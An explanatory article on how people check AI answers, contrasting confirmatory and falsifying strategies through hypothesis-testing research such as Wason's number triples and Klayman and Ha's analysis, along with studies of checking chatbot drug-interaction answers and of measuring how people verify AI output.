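# Confirming or trying to refute: how people check AI answers

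## What does it mean to confirm an AI answer, and what to try to refute it?

People often check an AI system's answer before they use it, by searching the web, opening a reference work, asking someone who knows the field, or putting the same question to another chatbot. Each of these is a form of hypothesis testing, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. A person has an idea that may be true or false, and must decide what evidence to look at, how to interpret it, and when they have seen enough. Researchers have often studied whether people look mainly for evidence that supports the idea or also for evidence that could refute it, and the same question applies to AI answers. The *checker* is the person who examines an answer before using it, and the *answer under test* is the AI's answer, treated as a hypothesis.

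### One answer, two checks

Suppose a patient who takes verapamil, a medicine for high blood pressure, is about to start Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, and asks a chatbot whether the two are safe together. *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, 2023) reports that pharmacists at Long Island University put 39 real questions from their drug information service to the free version of ChatGPT. In one of its answers, ChatGPT wrongly said that there were no reported interactions between these two medicines. They can interact, and together they may lower blood pressure too far.

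One checker types "Paxlovid verapamil safe together" into a search engine and scans the results for a page that supports the AI's answer. The web has a lot of material about both medicines, and some of it could seem to support the answer even if it is wrong, such as a general article on how well people tolerate Paxlovid or a forum post by someone who took both and felt fine.

Another checker opens the list of medicines that interact with Paxlovid and looks for verapamil. The prescribing information on the US drug regulator's site (FDA, 2025) begins with a warning about significant drug interactions. *Drug interactions*, a page from the manufacturer, Pfizer, has a table of them. It also lists the medicines most often involved when patients on Paxlovid had serious reactions. Second on that list are calcium channel blockers, a family of heart and blood pressure medicines that includes verapamil.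 *Before taking Paxlovid consider these drug interactions* (2022), a post on the physicians' blog KevinMD, lists verapamil by name.

A *confirmatory strategy* means choosing checks that a chatbot's answer would probably pass even if it were wrong. Searching for sources that agree with the answer is one such check, because the search would probably find some anyway. A *falsifying strategy* means choosing checks that the answer would probably fail if it were wrong. For example, if a chatbot wrongly said that two drugs were safe to take together, a list of drug interactions would probably have an entry for them. Someone who follows a falsifying strategy need not believe that the answer is false, or want it to be.

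### The kind of test and its result

This distinction is easily confused with the one between positive and negative tests. In a *positive test*, the checker examines a case where they should find something if the answer is right, while in a *negative test* they should find nothing if it is right. Either kind of test can support the answer or count against it.

| Check of "Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together" | Result that fits the answer | Result that goes against it |
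|---|---|---|
| Positive test: search for pages that call the pair safe | Such pages turn up | None turn up, or the results are full of warnings |
| Negative test: look for verapamil in Paxlovid's interaction list | No entry | An entry |

So the checker who searched for agreement could still have learned that the chatbot was wrong if the first result had been a warning. And passing a check against Pfizer's interaction table does not prove safety, since Pfizer describes the table as a guide.

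In this example the positive test is weak and the negative test strong, but only because of the example chosen. If the answer is reversed, the same action becomes the other kind of test. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked it for serious interactions only. It produced 726 alerts. Each alert claims that two medicines interact, so looking the pair up in a reference database is a positive test, because the database should list the interaction if the answer is right. UpToDate's interaction checker, the database used in the study, listed no interaction for 349 of the alerts, nearly half, so those positive tests contradicted GPT-5's answers.

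The exact share is uncertain because the researchers did not count deliberate combinations of similar medicines as interactions, and some of their figures are hard to reconcile. UpToDate's median is zero interactions per patient, yet 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious one. The limits of positive tests do not depend on the share, though. Ceylan and colleagues also counted 25 interactions that UpToDate rates as major and GPT-5 left out. Looking up GPT-5's alerts would not reveal these. A checker would need a negative test, which means looking up pairs that GPT-5 did not flag and that its answer therefore implies do not interact.

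The terms come from *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987), which pointed out that researchers had used "seeking disconfirmation" for two different things: examining cases where someone expects to find nothing, and examining the cases most likely to prove them wrong. These are only sometimes the same cases.

### Accepting and rejecting

After checking an AI answer, a person decides whether to accept it, and researchers have terms for how that decision can go. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong answers, as when the patient takes both medicines on the chatbot's word. *Underreliance* is rejecting right answers, as when a patient dismisses a correct "no interaction" because of one frightening forum post. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, case by case, which takes more than good average results.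 Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will do well on average without ever having told a right answer from a wrong one.

These words describe what a checker decided, so they are an unreliable guide to how the checker searched. A checker may look in the right place, find an outdated list, and accept a wrong answer, while another may look at nothing and happen to be right.

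### Wason's number triples

The classic evidence on how people search comes from an experiment unrelated to AI, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason saw 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time and told each of them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, along with their reason for choosing each set. After each one, Wason said whether it fitted the rule. Students were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they got it, gave up, or ran past 45 minutes.

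The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Wason chose it because most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of something narrower, such as numbers going up by two. Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student who tests only such triples, like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, will always hear "yes" and never learn that the rule is wider. A triple that breaks the student's guess, such as 2, 4, 7, would expose the error. This is a negative test because the guess predicts that the triple won't fit, and the unexpected "yes" refutes the guess.

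Six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule.

Wason used the students' written records to count how often, before that first announcement, their triples clashed with the reasons they had already given and how often they agreed with them. The average ratio of clashes to agreements was 1.79 for the six who succeeded and 0.24 for the 22 who got it wrong. The six also tried more triples (8.0 on average against 3.68), and a larger share of their triples broke the hidden rule and got a "no" (0.21 against 0.04).

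Two of the records show the contrast. A 25-year-old woman began with even numbers rising by two, then by four, then tried 6, 4, 2 and was told "no". She then tried 2, 6, 8, then 8, 54, 98, then 1, 17, 23, dropping one feature of her guess after another, and announced "ascending numbers" after nine minutes. A 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. She wrote that the numbers "can hardly have any other connection" and announced that the rule was adding two. She then announced two more wrong rules and gave up at 45 minutes.

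Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when the situation does not look scientific. He thought they were capable of it, since the method is not hard to apply, but were not ready to try to refute an idea and put up with a "no". He saw which triples people chose and why, so he did not have to guess their strategy from the final answer, which is a strength many later studies lack. But his sample was small and came entirely from psychology courses. Wason also granted that the 13 students who announced a single wrong rule may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, and ten of them gave the correct rule on their next attempt. The stronger claim, that students were unable or unwilling to test their ideas, therefore rests on nine people.

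There is also the design. Klayman and Ha showed that the students' habit was a preference for positive tests, and that it failed because no positive test of "up by two" could come out negative under this particular rule. Had the hidden rule been "three even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 would have been a positive test of "up by two" and would have refuted it at once. (Outside the laboratory, they argued, positive tests are often the better choice.)

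### Where bias can enter a check

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Memory matters less when a check takes five minutes, and Wason removed it from his task by giving students a record sheet. The bias can still affect what people choose to look at, how they interpret what they find, and when they stop.

The number triples are the famous example of a one-sided choice of what to look for, and typing "safe together" into a search engine is an everyday one. But such a choice does not have to lead to a wrong belief. McKenzie's *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, a handbook chapter on this research, stresses that people can allow for it afterwards. Someone who knows they have searched only for agreement can give that agreement little weight. On this view, the students' mistake was less in the triples they picked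 than in the confidence they drew from them.

Wason's task left little room for interpretation, because every result was a plain yes or no. Even so, three students who were told their rule was wrong then announced the same rule in different words, apparently believing it was new. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a mistake in its wording. The pages people read to check an AI answer leave far more room for interpretation. For example, Pfizer tells prescribers to work out whether another medicine needs a changed dose, a pause or extra monitoring. A checker who hopes to read "safe" may take "monitor" as permission.

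It is hard to say when such a reading is an error. In McKenzie's example, a person who hears that the Earth is cone-shaped is right to doubt the speaker more than the belief that the Earth is round. Similarly, a checker who discounts a single odd web page because the chatbot has a good record may be reasoning soundly.

When a checker stops gets less attention, but it may be the most common reason a check of an AI answer goes wrong. Someone who stops at the first page that agrees, but keeps reading after one that disagrees, will believe the answer more often than the evidence warrants, even if they chose every page well and read it fairly. Wason's figures fit this, since the students who failed stopped after fewer than half as many triples as those who succeeded. But the figures don't establish it, because the six who succeeded also chose different triples, and his instructions asked everyone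 to use as few sets of numbers as possible, which encourages stopping early.

These tendencies can also add up. For example, McKenzie describes how people prefer positive tests and are also more impressed by something present than by something missing. The favourable result of a positive test is something visible, such as a page with the word "safe" on it, while for a negative test it is something missing from a list.

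### How an AI answer differs from a guess about numbers

Wason's students made up their own hypotheses and tended to keep them. In 18 of the 22 wrong first announcements, the student's reason for the first triple reappeared as at least part of the announced rule. Someone checking an AI answer is given the hypothesis, which could make it easier to give up, since nobody's pride is involved. Being given a hypothesis could also make it harder to think of an alternative, and seeing an answer first may pull the checker's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring.

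The answer also arrives in fluent prose, often with what looks like supporting evidence. When the Long Island pharmacists asked ChatGPT for references, only eight of its 39 responses included any, and all eight included some that do not exist. Counting the references without opening them does not test the answer. Fluent prose can also hide the fact that an answer contains nothing a search could refute. *Can ChatGPT be trusted to provide medication information to patients*, in Drug Topics, describes an assessment in which ChatGPT often lost points on interactions because it did not list risky medicines and only advised patients to tell their doctor about everything they take.

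The source's record also matters. The obvious guess in Wason's task was wrong by design, whereas current AI systems are often right, though how often depends heavily on the question. In the assessment that Drug Topics describes, 92.5% of ChatGPT's answers about medicines were correct and 80.8% were complete. The pharmacists in 2023 found only 10 of 39 answers satisfactory, but Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, points out that questions reach a drug information centre mostly because they have no obvious answer. Accuracy has also improved with newer models. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025), a comparison on drug questions in Thai, ChatGPT-4o gave the largest share of fully correct and complete answers, whereas the older version 3.5 had generally done badly.

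When an AI is usually right, a poor method of checking its answers is hard to notice. If 92.5% of the answers are correct, a checker who looks only for agreement, and always finds it, will accept a wrong answer about once in 13 times, and the other 12 times the check will seem to have worked.

Wason's students had another advantage, an experimenter who knew the rule and told them truthfully whether each triple fit it. Those who announced a wrong rule found out within seconds. A patient who accepts the wrong answer about verapamil may find out only when their blood pressure drops.

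## When does looking for agreement work, and when does it mislead?

Whether a search for agreement can expose a wrong answer depends on how the answer is wrong. Suppose a state has 200 business statutes, and a lawyer asks a chatbot to list the ones that apply to a client's new shop. In a positive test, she reads a statute on the list to see whether it really applies. This can find only *false inclusions*, which are listed statutes that do not apply. In a negative test, she reads a statute that is not on the list to see whether it applies after all. This can find only *omissions*, which are statutes that apply but are missing from the list.

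### Five ways a list can match or miss the truth

Klayman and Ha compared the set of cases that a hypothesis picks out with the set of cases where what it predicts is present. For the lawyer, these are the statutes on the chatbot's list and the statutes that apply. Two such sets can be related in five ways.

| Relation | What is on the chatbot's list | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
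|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exactly the statutes that apply | No | No |
| List inside the truth | Only statutes that apply, but not all of them | No | Yes |
| Truth inside the list | All the statutes that apply, and some that do not | Yes | No |
| Overlapping | Some that apply and some that do not, with others missing | Yes | Yes |
| Disjoint | None of the statutes that apply | Yes, every time | Yes |

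Most of Wason's students made a guess that was too narrow, as in the second row. In the first row every check passes, but the lawyer could be sure of the list only after reading all 200 statutes, whereas a single failed check would refute it. Philosophers such as Karl Popper based their advice to scientists on this asymmetry.

The lawyer does not know which row she is in, and she cannot find out from a run of passed checks. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes television commercials are the way to advertise its products. If in fact any visual medium works, every new commercial will succeed, and the company will never learn that magazine advertisements would have succeeded too. If only prime-time television works, a daytime commercial will fail and reveal the mistake. If humour is the key, the company could discover its mistake from either a serious commercial that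 fails or a funny radio advertisement that unexpectedly succeeds.

### Why positive tests often find errors faster

People rarely know how their hypothesis relates to the truth, so Klayman and Ha asked which kind of test is more likely to refute it if the case is picked at random. Suppose the chatbot lists 10 statutes, and 8 of them are among the 10 that apply. The list then has two false inclusions and two omissions. These numbers match because the list is the right length, so each wrongly included statute takes the place of one that applies.

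A random positive test exposes an error 2 times in 10. A random negative test does so 2 times in 190, or about 1%, because the same number of errors is spread over many more statutes. The lawyer would need to read three statutes from the list, or 56 of the others, to have a better than even chance of finding an error.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose the list covers a share *p* of all cases, and the same share truly apply. False inclusions and omissions then each make up the same share of all cases, *e*.

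- Chance that a random positive test refutes the list: *e* / *p*
- Chance that a random negative test refutes it: *e* / (1 − *p*)

Dividing one by the other gives (1 − *p*) / *p*. For the statutes that is 0.95 / 0.05, so a positive test is 19 times as likely to expose an error. Positive tests are better whenever *p* is below one half. This is still true if the list is too long, provided it covers less than half of all cases. If the list is too short, which test is better depends on how many errors there are of each kind.

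Klayman and Ha thought that most hypotheses people test in real life concern something true of a minority of cases, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. They add that if 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would probably study what makes the other 20% immune. Even Wason's broad rule, any increasing numbers, fits only about one triple in six. Positive tests failed in his task because the guess "up by two" covers far fewer triples than the true rule, so the condition that both sets be equally large did not hold.

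Now suppose the chatbot lists only the 8 correct statutes. The lawyer can read all eight, find that each one applies, and feel surer of the list, although two statutes are still missing. Positive tests can't reveal the omission because they only check statutes on the list. A negative test, which checks a random statute that isn't on the list, would reveal it only 2 times in 192.

She doesn't have to pick at random, though. If she can narrow the 192 down to 12 on closely related subjects, and both omissions are among them, each negative test has a 1 in 6 chance of finding one. She can also take a statute she already knows applies, perhaps from a colleague's file on a similar shop, and check whether the chatbot listed it. Klayman and Ha call this a positive target test. If the statutes she knows are a fair sample of the ten that apply, she will find an omission 2 times in 10. In medicine, someone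 could check whether GPT-5 left out any serious interactions that a reference database reports for a patient. But this works only if the outside source is independent of the AI's answer, since a colleague's file could be missing the same two statutes.

One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, who may worry most about hiring someone incompetent, with a doctor facing a dangerous infectious disease, for whom missing a case is worse than treating someone unnecessarily. For the lawyer, a false inclusion might waste an hour of reading, but an omission might get her client fined. She could reasonably spend most of her time on negative tests even though each one is less likely to find anything.

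### What a passed check is worth

So far, every check has given a reliable yes or no. The sources people use to check AI answers make mistakes of their own, so a pass may be misleading, and so may a failure. What matters then is the *diagnosticity* of the check, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure is the likelihood ratio: how probable a result is if the answer is right, divided by how probable it is if the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result on belief:

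odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

In another invented example, an AI system is right 75% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1. Check A is to look for a web page that agrees. Right answers pass it 95% of the time, but wrong ones pass 70% of the time, because the web has pages supporting many false claims. Check B is to look up the exact point in a good reference work. Right answers pass it 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%.

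A pass on Check A has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, and raises the odds that the answer is right to about 4 to 1, a belief of 80%. A pass on Check B has a ratio of 4.5 and raises belief to 93%. A fail on Check B has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.80, or one eighth, and lowers belief to 27%. These figures are easier to follow as counts out of 400 answers, of which 300 are right and 100 are wrong.

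| | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Belief after a pass | Right answers that fail | Wrong answers that fail | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 285 | 70 | 80% | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| Check B | 270 | 20 | 93% | 30 | 80 | 27% |

Failing to find a page that agrees, as in Check A, is almost as bad a sign as a failure on Check B. But Check A catches only 30% of wrong answers, compared with 80% for Check B. Check B also fails more right answers, 30 to Check A's 15. A checker who took every failure as disproof would reject all 30, which is underreliance. An answer that fails Check B still has a 27% chance of being right, so it makes more sense to check again.

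This calculation doesn't depend on whether a check is a positive or a negative test. Klayman and Ha illustrate this with experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Participants often asked "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that, so the question does little to tell them apart. In other studies, people testing whether someone was an introvert asked "Are you shy?", which is also a positive test but separates the two groups well. Opening the references in a chatbot's answer is a positive test too, because they should exist if the answer is sound. It is a good test because any reference the chatbot made up will fail it.

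People do notice diagnosticity, or how well a question separates the possibilities. McKenzie describes experiments about an imaginary planet with equal numbers of two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos. Participants saw how common various features were in each kind and chose which feature to ask a creature about. They strongly tended to choose features that separated the two kinds well. In one example, 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle a lot, while 50% of Gloms and 10% of Fizos exhale fire. The two questions are equally informative on average, but people who were testing whether a creature was a Glom preferred to ask about gurgling.

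The creature will say yes to gurgling 70% of the time and to exhaling fire 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a yes to gurgling raises the probability that it is a Glom from 50% to only 64%, while a yes to exhaling fire raises it to 83%. People thus leaned towards the question that their hypothesis would probably pass, even though passing it is weaker evidence. This preference harms only people who treat every yes as equally strong evidence.

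### The case for positive tests

Klayman and Ha considered someone testing whether a single hypothesis is right. In *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) considered someone trying to find the true rule among a great many possible ones. If that person could keep every possible rule in mind, the best case to ask about would be one that fits half of them, because either answer would eliminate half. A case that fits only 1% of the rules is a poor choice, because 99% of the time the answer will be no, which eliminates only that 1%.

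However, people usually keep only one or a few of the possible rules in mind. If most possible rules are *sparse*, meaning that each covers less than half of all cases, then a case picked at random will fit too few of them to be useful. Asking about a case that fits the rule one has in mind brings the number of matching rules closer to half. Navarro and Perfors showed mathematically that positive tests are therefore close to the best strategy, even when the rules have some exceptions.

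Navarro and Perfors also explained why the rules people think of tend to be sparse. They argued that a good category is one whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The members of a small group can be unusually alike, as 2, 4 and 6 are, but in a large group the similarities and differences average out. They checked this against people's similarity ratings for numbers, family relationships and countries, and in all three the best categories tended to be small.

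The advantage of positive tests shrinks, though, as a person rules out the possibility of alternatives they have not thought of. Once they know all the remaining candidates, the best check is one that distinguishes between them. This matters for AI answers because the person checking often has a short list of candidates. Suppose a patient knows that one of two medicines caused a rash, and a chatbot says the first one did. The patient should look for something on which the two medicines differ, such as how soon a rash usually appears. A page saying that the first can cause rashes would not help if the second can too.

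Austerweil and Griffiths made a stronger claim about a narrower situation. In *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011), they proved that when each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing the predicted outcome is the best strategy both for gaining information and for refuting the current hypothesis. The proof assumes that people make predictions in line with Bayes' rule and test the hypothesis they think most probable. Four experiments supported those assumptions.

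Suppose a chatbot says that a filing deadline is 14 March, and the checker thinks this is 60% likely. Checking whether the deadline is 14 March has a 40% chance of refuting the answer. Checking whether it is 21 March has a smaller chance, because it refutes the answer only if 21 March is the true date, and all the other possible dates share that 40%. So when an answer is a precise date, name or figure, the checker is right to look for agreement with that exact answer, as long as the source is good.

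Another defence of looking for agreement changes what counts as a good test. In another of Wason's puzzles, which Klayman and Ha discuss, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its reverse. Only E and 7 can refute the rule, because only a vowel with an odd number breaks it. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

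Oaksford and Chater (1994) treated such choices as attempts to gain information. On this view, which Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan set out in *Active inference in concept learning*, people should choose the question they expect to leave them least uncertain, whether or not it could refute anything. If vowels and even numbers are both rare, a vowel behind the 4 would be unlikely unless the rule were true, so turning that card over can be sensible. But the best check depends on how one measures information. Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) note that the check that most reduces uncertainty may not be the one that most improves the chance of a correct final judgement. For someone deciding whether to take two medicines together, the final judgement matters more.

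Poletiek (1996), in *Paradoxes of falsification*, questioned whether people can follow the advice to falsify. Participants in her experiments felt it was impossible. Whether they got refuting results depended on how good their hypothesis was, not on how they tested it, and in some conditions those results made it harder to discover the truth. The difficulty makes sense when the hypothesis is one's own, because someone who has put forward their best guess expects it to survive and would have to go against their own judgment to choose a test they expect it to fail. A person who checks an AI's answer has made no such guess, and only has to ask what they would see if the answer were wrong.

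Poletiek also argued that confirming and falsifying prescribe the same tests, even though the two ideals belong to rival schools of philosophy. Checks A and B show why. B is the better choice both for getting the strongest possible support for an answer, because a pass raises belief to 93%, and for catching wrong answers, because it catches 80% of them. It does both because wrong answers seldom pass it. Klayman and Ha also showed that the total rise in belief from passes equals the total fall from failures. Across the 400 answers, Check B produces 290 passes that raise belief by about 18 percentage points each and 110 failures that lower it by about 48 points each.

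This argument is correct about people who want good evidence for their belief, but many people who look for agreement just want to find some. A checker who stops at the first page with the answer "safe" has chosen Check A, which is still worse than Check B despite the equivalence. The equivalence does show that wanting confirmation is harmless if the person looks for it where a wrong answer is unlikely to be confirmed.

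### When a source on one's own side is the better choice

Even if wanting confirmation is harmless in itself, it might lead people to the wrong sources. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, tested this with 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each participant saw an urn of 20 balls, some green and some orange, and earned $10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers to report to them. One adviser leaned towards green and the other towards orange. Both followed fixed probabilities, which the participants knew, and neither was an AI system.

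In some rounds, the advisers could make false reports. The green-leaning one always reported green balls correctly but called 30% of orange balls green. The orange-leaning one did the reverse. In other rounds, the advisers never reported falsely but sometimes gave no report. The green-leaning one identified 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, and the orange-leaning one did the reverse.

Suppose 15 of the 20 balls are green, so the participant starts out believing in green. From the study's probabilities one can work out how often the best possible guesses would be right:

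| How the advisers mislead | Green-leaning adviser | Orange-leaning adviser |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Missing reports | 82.5% | 92.5% |

With false reports, the adviser on the participant's own side is better because it errs only on orange balls, which are few. It says "orange" only when the ball is orange, so this rarer verdict is also the more valuable one. With missing reports, the opposing adviser is better. The participant will guess green anyway if no report comes, so they need an adviser that will usually tell them when the ball is orange.

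Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers could make false reports, but only 52% of the time, barely above chance, when reports could be missing. They understood the task, since they chose correctly 89% of the time in control rounds where one adviser was plainly more informative.

The researchers inferred each person's rule from 12 choices they observed directly. About 70% of participants fitted one of four rules with at most two exceptions, compared with 7.7% of simulated participants who chose at random. Among those who fitted a rule, 35% chose the better adviser whichever way the advisers misled. Another 35% always chose the adviser on their own side, 17% always chose the opposing one, and the rest chose whichever was more likely to settle the matter with certainty. Those who chose the better adviser achieved 91% of the possible improvement in their guesses, while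 those who always chose the adviser on their own side achieved less than half.

Pride and wishful thinking cannot explain these results, because participants had little reason to want a ball to be green and the contents of the urn changed from round to round. Many participants said they followed their rule on purpose and thought it was a good one. Charness and colleagues concluded that people seek agreement partly because they misjudge which source is more informative. Participants who did worse on tests of reasoning were also more likely to use a poor rule. But participants had exact figures for how each adviser erred, and they got no feedback between rounds. A person choosing between websites has no such figures, and a page that leans towards an answer may both contain false claims and omit information.

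The result also helps explain the check of Paxlovid and verapamil. A list of drug interactions includes dangerous pairs and has nothing on safe ones. For a patient who already thinks that two medicines are safe together, it works like the adviser that usually identifies the less expected colour. A forum where people mostly post about combinations that went well has little information on harmful ones. The advice changes when a source may give false reports. A warning against a combination deserves a lot of weight if it comes from a company that wants to sell the medicine to as many people as possible.

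### Which errors each check can find

False inclusions and omissions are errors in what an answer lists. An answer can also be *overgeneral*, when it states a rule that has exceptions. Suppose the chatbot tells the lawyer that all permits under the state's business code last one year, but one in 20 lasts longer. This rule has the same structure as the one about the four cards, so a permit under another code cannot refute it, however long that permit lasts, just as the K card cannot refute the rule about vowels.

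Looking up permits under the business code is a positive test, but if she picks five at random, she has only a 23% chance of finding an exception. She will do better if she starts with the permits most likely to be exceptions, or takes one that she knows lasts longer than a year and checks whether it falls under the code. The second check is equivalent to turning over the 7. People find this step hard with letters and numbers but much easier in a familiar setting. Klayman and Ha report that when the rule was that anyone drinking beer in a campus pub must be over 19, people were much more likely to check both the beer drinkers and those who were under age.

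| Error in the AI answer | Checks that can expose it | Checks that the answer will pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| False inclusion, such as a reference that does not exist | Look up the items it gives | Look for items it left out |
| Omission, such as a missing drug interaction | Look up likely items it left out, or start from items known to belong | Look up the items it gives |
| Overgeneral claim, such as "all permits last one year" | Look up likely exceptions, or start from a known exception and see whether the claim covers it | Look up typical examples, or cases the claim does not cover |

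Which error to look for depends partly on the question the AI was asked. If the question calls for one date or name, there is no list that could be incomplete, so looking for agreement in a good source can settle whether the answer is right. If it asks for everything that applies, the answer may leave items out and still look complete because each item it lists is correct.

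## How can a study tell which strategy a person is using?

Suppose two patients want to check a chatbot's claim that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together, and both open Pfizer's table of drug interactions. One looks for verapamil, while the other reads the introduction, sees nothing alarming and closes the page. A browsing log would record the same click for both, and perhaps the same two minutes on the page. But only the patient who looks for verapamil is likely to find out if the chatbot is wrong.

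Researchers often measure checking by how much of it people do. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey of AI users, classed people as verifiers if they reported comparing AI output with any outside source, then counted how many different sources they used. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a fact-checking task with a GPT-4o chatbot, after which participants reported how much they had verified. The researchers scored them from 0 to 4 based on how many kinds of method they said they had used. On counts like these, someone who reads four pages that repeat the same mistake scores higher than someone who goes straight to the one source that would expose it.

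The time a person spends on a check is also a poor guide to their strategy. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists analyse their own tissue images with Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic that ran on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. One of them wanted to look at a result in napari, an image viewer, and spent the 24 minutes after the first failed attempt getting it to work, which was only preparation for the check.

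The final decision doesn't always show which strategy a person used, either. Another biologist in the study suspected an error, compared the agent's output with the original image, and then accepted the output, saying, "Sorry, my mistake. It's actually good." Someone who accepted the output without checking it would have made the same decision.

### What to record about each check

To tell the strategies apart, a researcher needs to know what was in each check. Five things help, shown here for the two medicines.

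| What to record | Suggests a confirmatory strategy | Suggests a falsifying strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query | "Paxlovid verapamil safe together" | "Paxlovid interactions list" |
| Result expected before looking | "It will say they're fine" | "If the chatbot is wrong, verapamil will be on this list" |
| Part of the answer checked | Whether people tolerate each medicine well | Whether the two interact |
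| What followed a surprising warning | A search for a page without one | A look at what the warning is based on |
| When the checker stopped | At the first page that agreed | After looking where an error would show |

None of these signs is enough alone to show which strategy a person is using. A patient may type "safe together" because that is the natural way to ask, and then read every warning that comes up. Stopping after one page is sensible if the page comes from a good reference work.

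The expected result is probably the most useful of the five, because it shows whether the checker had any idea what would count against the answer. The researcher has to ask for it before the checker looks, since people who know the result may misremember what they expected. But asking "What would you see if the answer were wrong?" may make people check more carefully. A study could ask only half of its participants this question and compare their searches with the other half's.

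It matters which part of an AI answer a person checks, because a thorough check of one part can miss an error in another. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) has a coding scheme for how students say they verify AI answers. It distinguishes between solving the problem again themselves, following the AI's steps, and checking whether the AI read the diagram and the given values correctly. If the AI misreads the diagram but makes no algebra mistakes, a student who only follows the steps will find nothing wrong.

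### What recordings, spoken thoughts and logs miss

A screen recording shows people's queries, which pages they looked at and in what order, but not what they noticed. Hugie and colleagues coded 104 glances, 75 close inspections and 22 returns to the same result. They defined a glance as a brief look without zooming or comparing, so an expert who spotted a fault at once would be counted as glancing. The researchers say their counts do not measure time spent or errors found.

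Participants also thought aloud, which revealed something a recording alone would have missed. One biologist was examining unusually large cells that the agent had flagged and said, "Okay, these are just big cells," attributing their size to the tissue. But the agent had used an unsuitable method to draw the cell boundaries. The biologist had noticed evidence of the problem and explained it away. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same person named large cells as a reason to question a result. Researchers relying on the questionnaire would have got the impression that the biologist had been suspicious of these cells.

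Thinking aloud also has limits. People leave some thoughts unsaid, particularly when they judge quickly, and they may check more carefully when two researchers are listening, as in these sessions.

Logs can record people without an observer and can cover many more of them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people doing three tasks with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, pauses, copying and pasting. It recorded the length of a copied passage and the number of keys pressed, but not the words. It could show that someone had left the chatbot's page for another tab, but not whether they went there to look for agreement with the chatbot's answer.

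The researchers then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and compared them with how many of the chatbot's errors people had accepted. While planning a trip, people who accepted many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, compared with one to three times for those who accepted few. In two of the tasks, scrolling through the instructions at the start was associated with accepting few errors. Liu and colleagues inferred from the scrolling that people were reading carefully, and some participants' accounts of their approach support that. The researchers gave each stretch the person's score for the whole task, so the results show how people who accepted many errors tended to behave, not which action led someone to accept a particular error.

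### Detecting bias from the order of actions

Researchers can learn more from a log if people enter their reasoning as they go. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* (Crowley, Legowski and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of 71 pathologists, from first-year trainees to doctors in their second year of independent practice. The study did not involve AI answers. The participants diagnosed skin diseases from digital slides in 2,230 cases, using software in which they named each visual finding, hypothesis and diagnosis when they reached it. Before each set of cases, they studied the relevant diseases for 20 minutes so that lack of knowledge was less likely to be mistaken for bias.

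The researchers wrote a separate rule for each of eight tendencies, including anchoring, and had a program apply the rules to the records. A case counted as confirmation bias if the pathologist entered a wrong diagnosis and then a finding that supported it. A case counted as *search satisficing*, or stopping too soon, if the pathologist entered a hypothesis, accepted it as the diagnosis without adding any findings in between, and closed the case with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

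The pathologists misdiagnosed about two thirds of their cases. The program detected confirmation bias in 0.7% of the misdiagnosed cases and stopping too soon in 33.5%. The rule for detecting confirmation bias is very hard to meet, so the low figure doesn't show that one-sided searching hardly matters. Pathologists normally enter the diagnosis last, so the rule would miss anyone who looked for support beforehand. Crowley and colleagues add that the program could not detect a search for a finding that the participant never entered.

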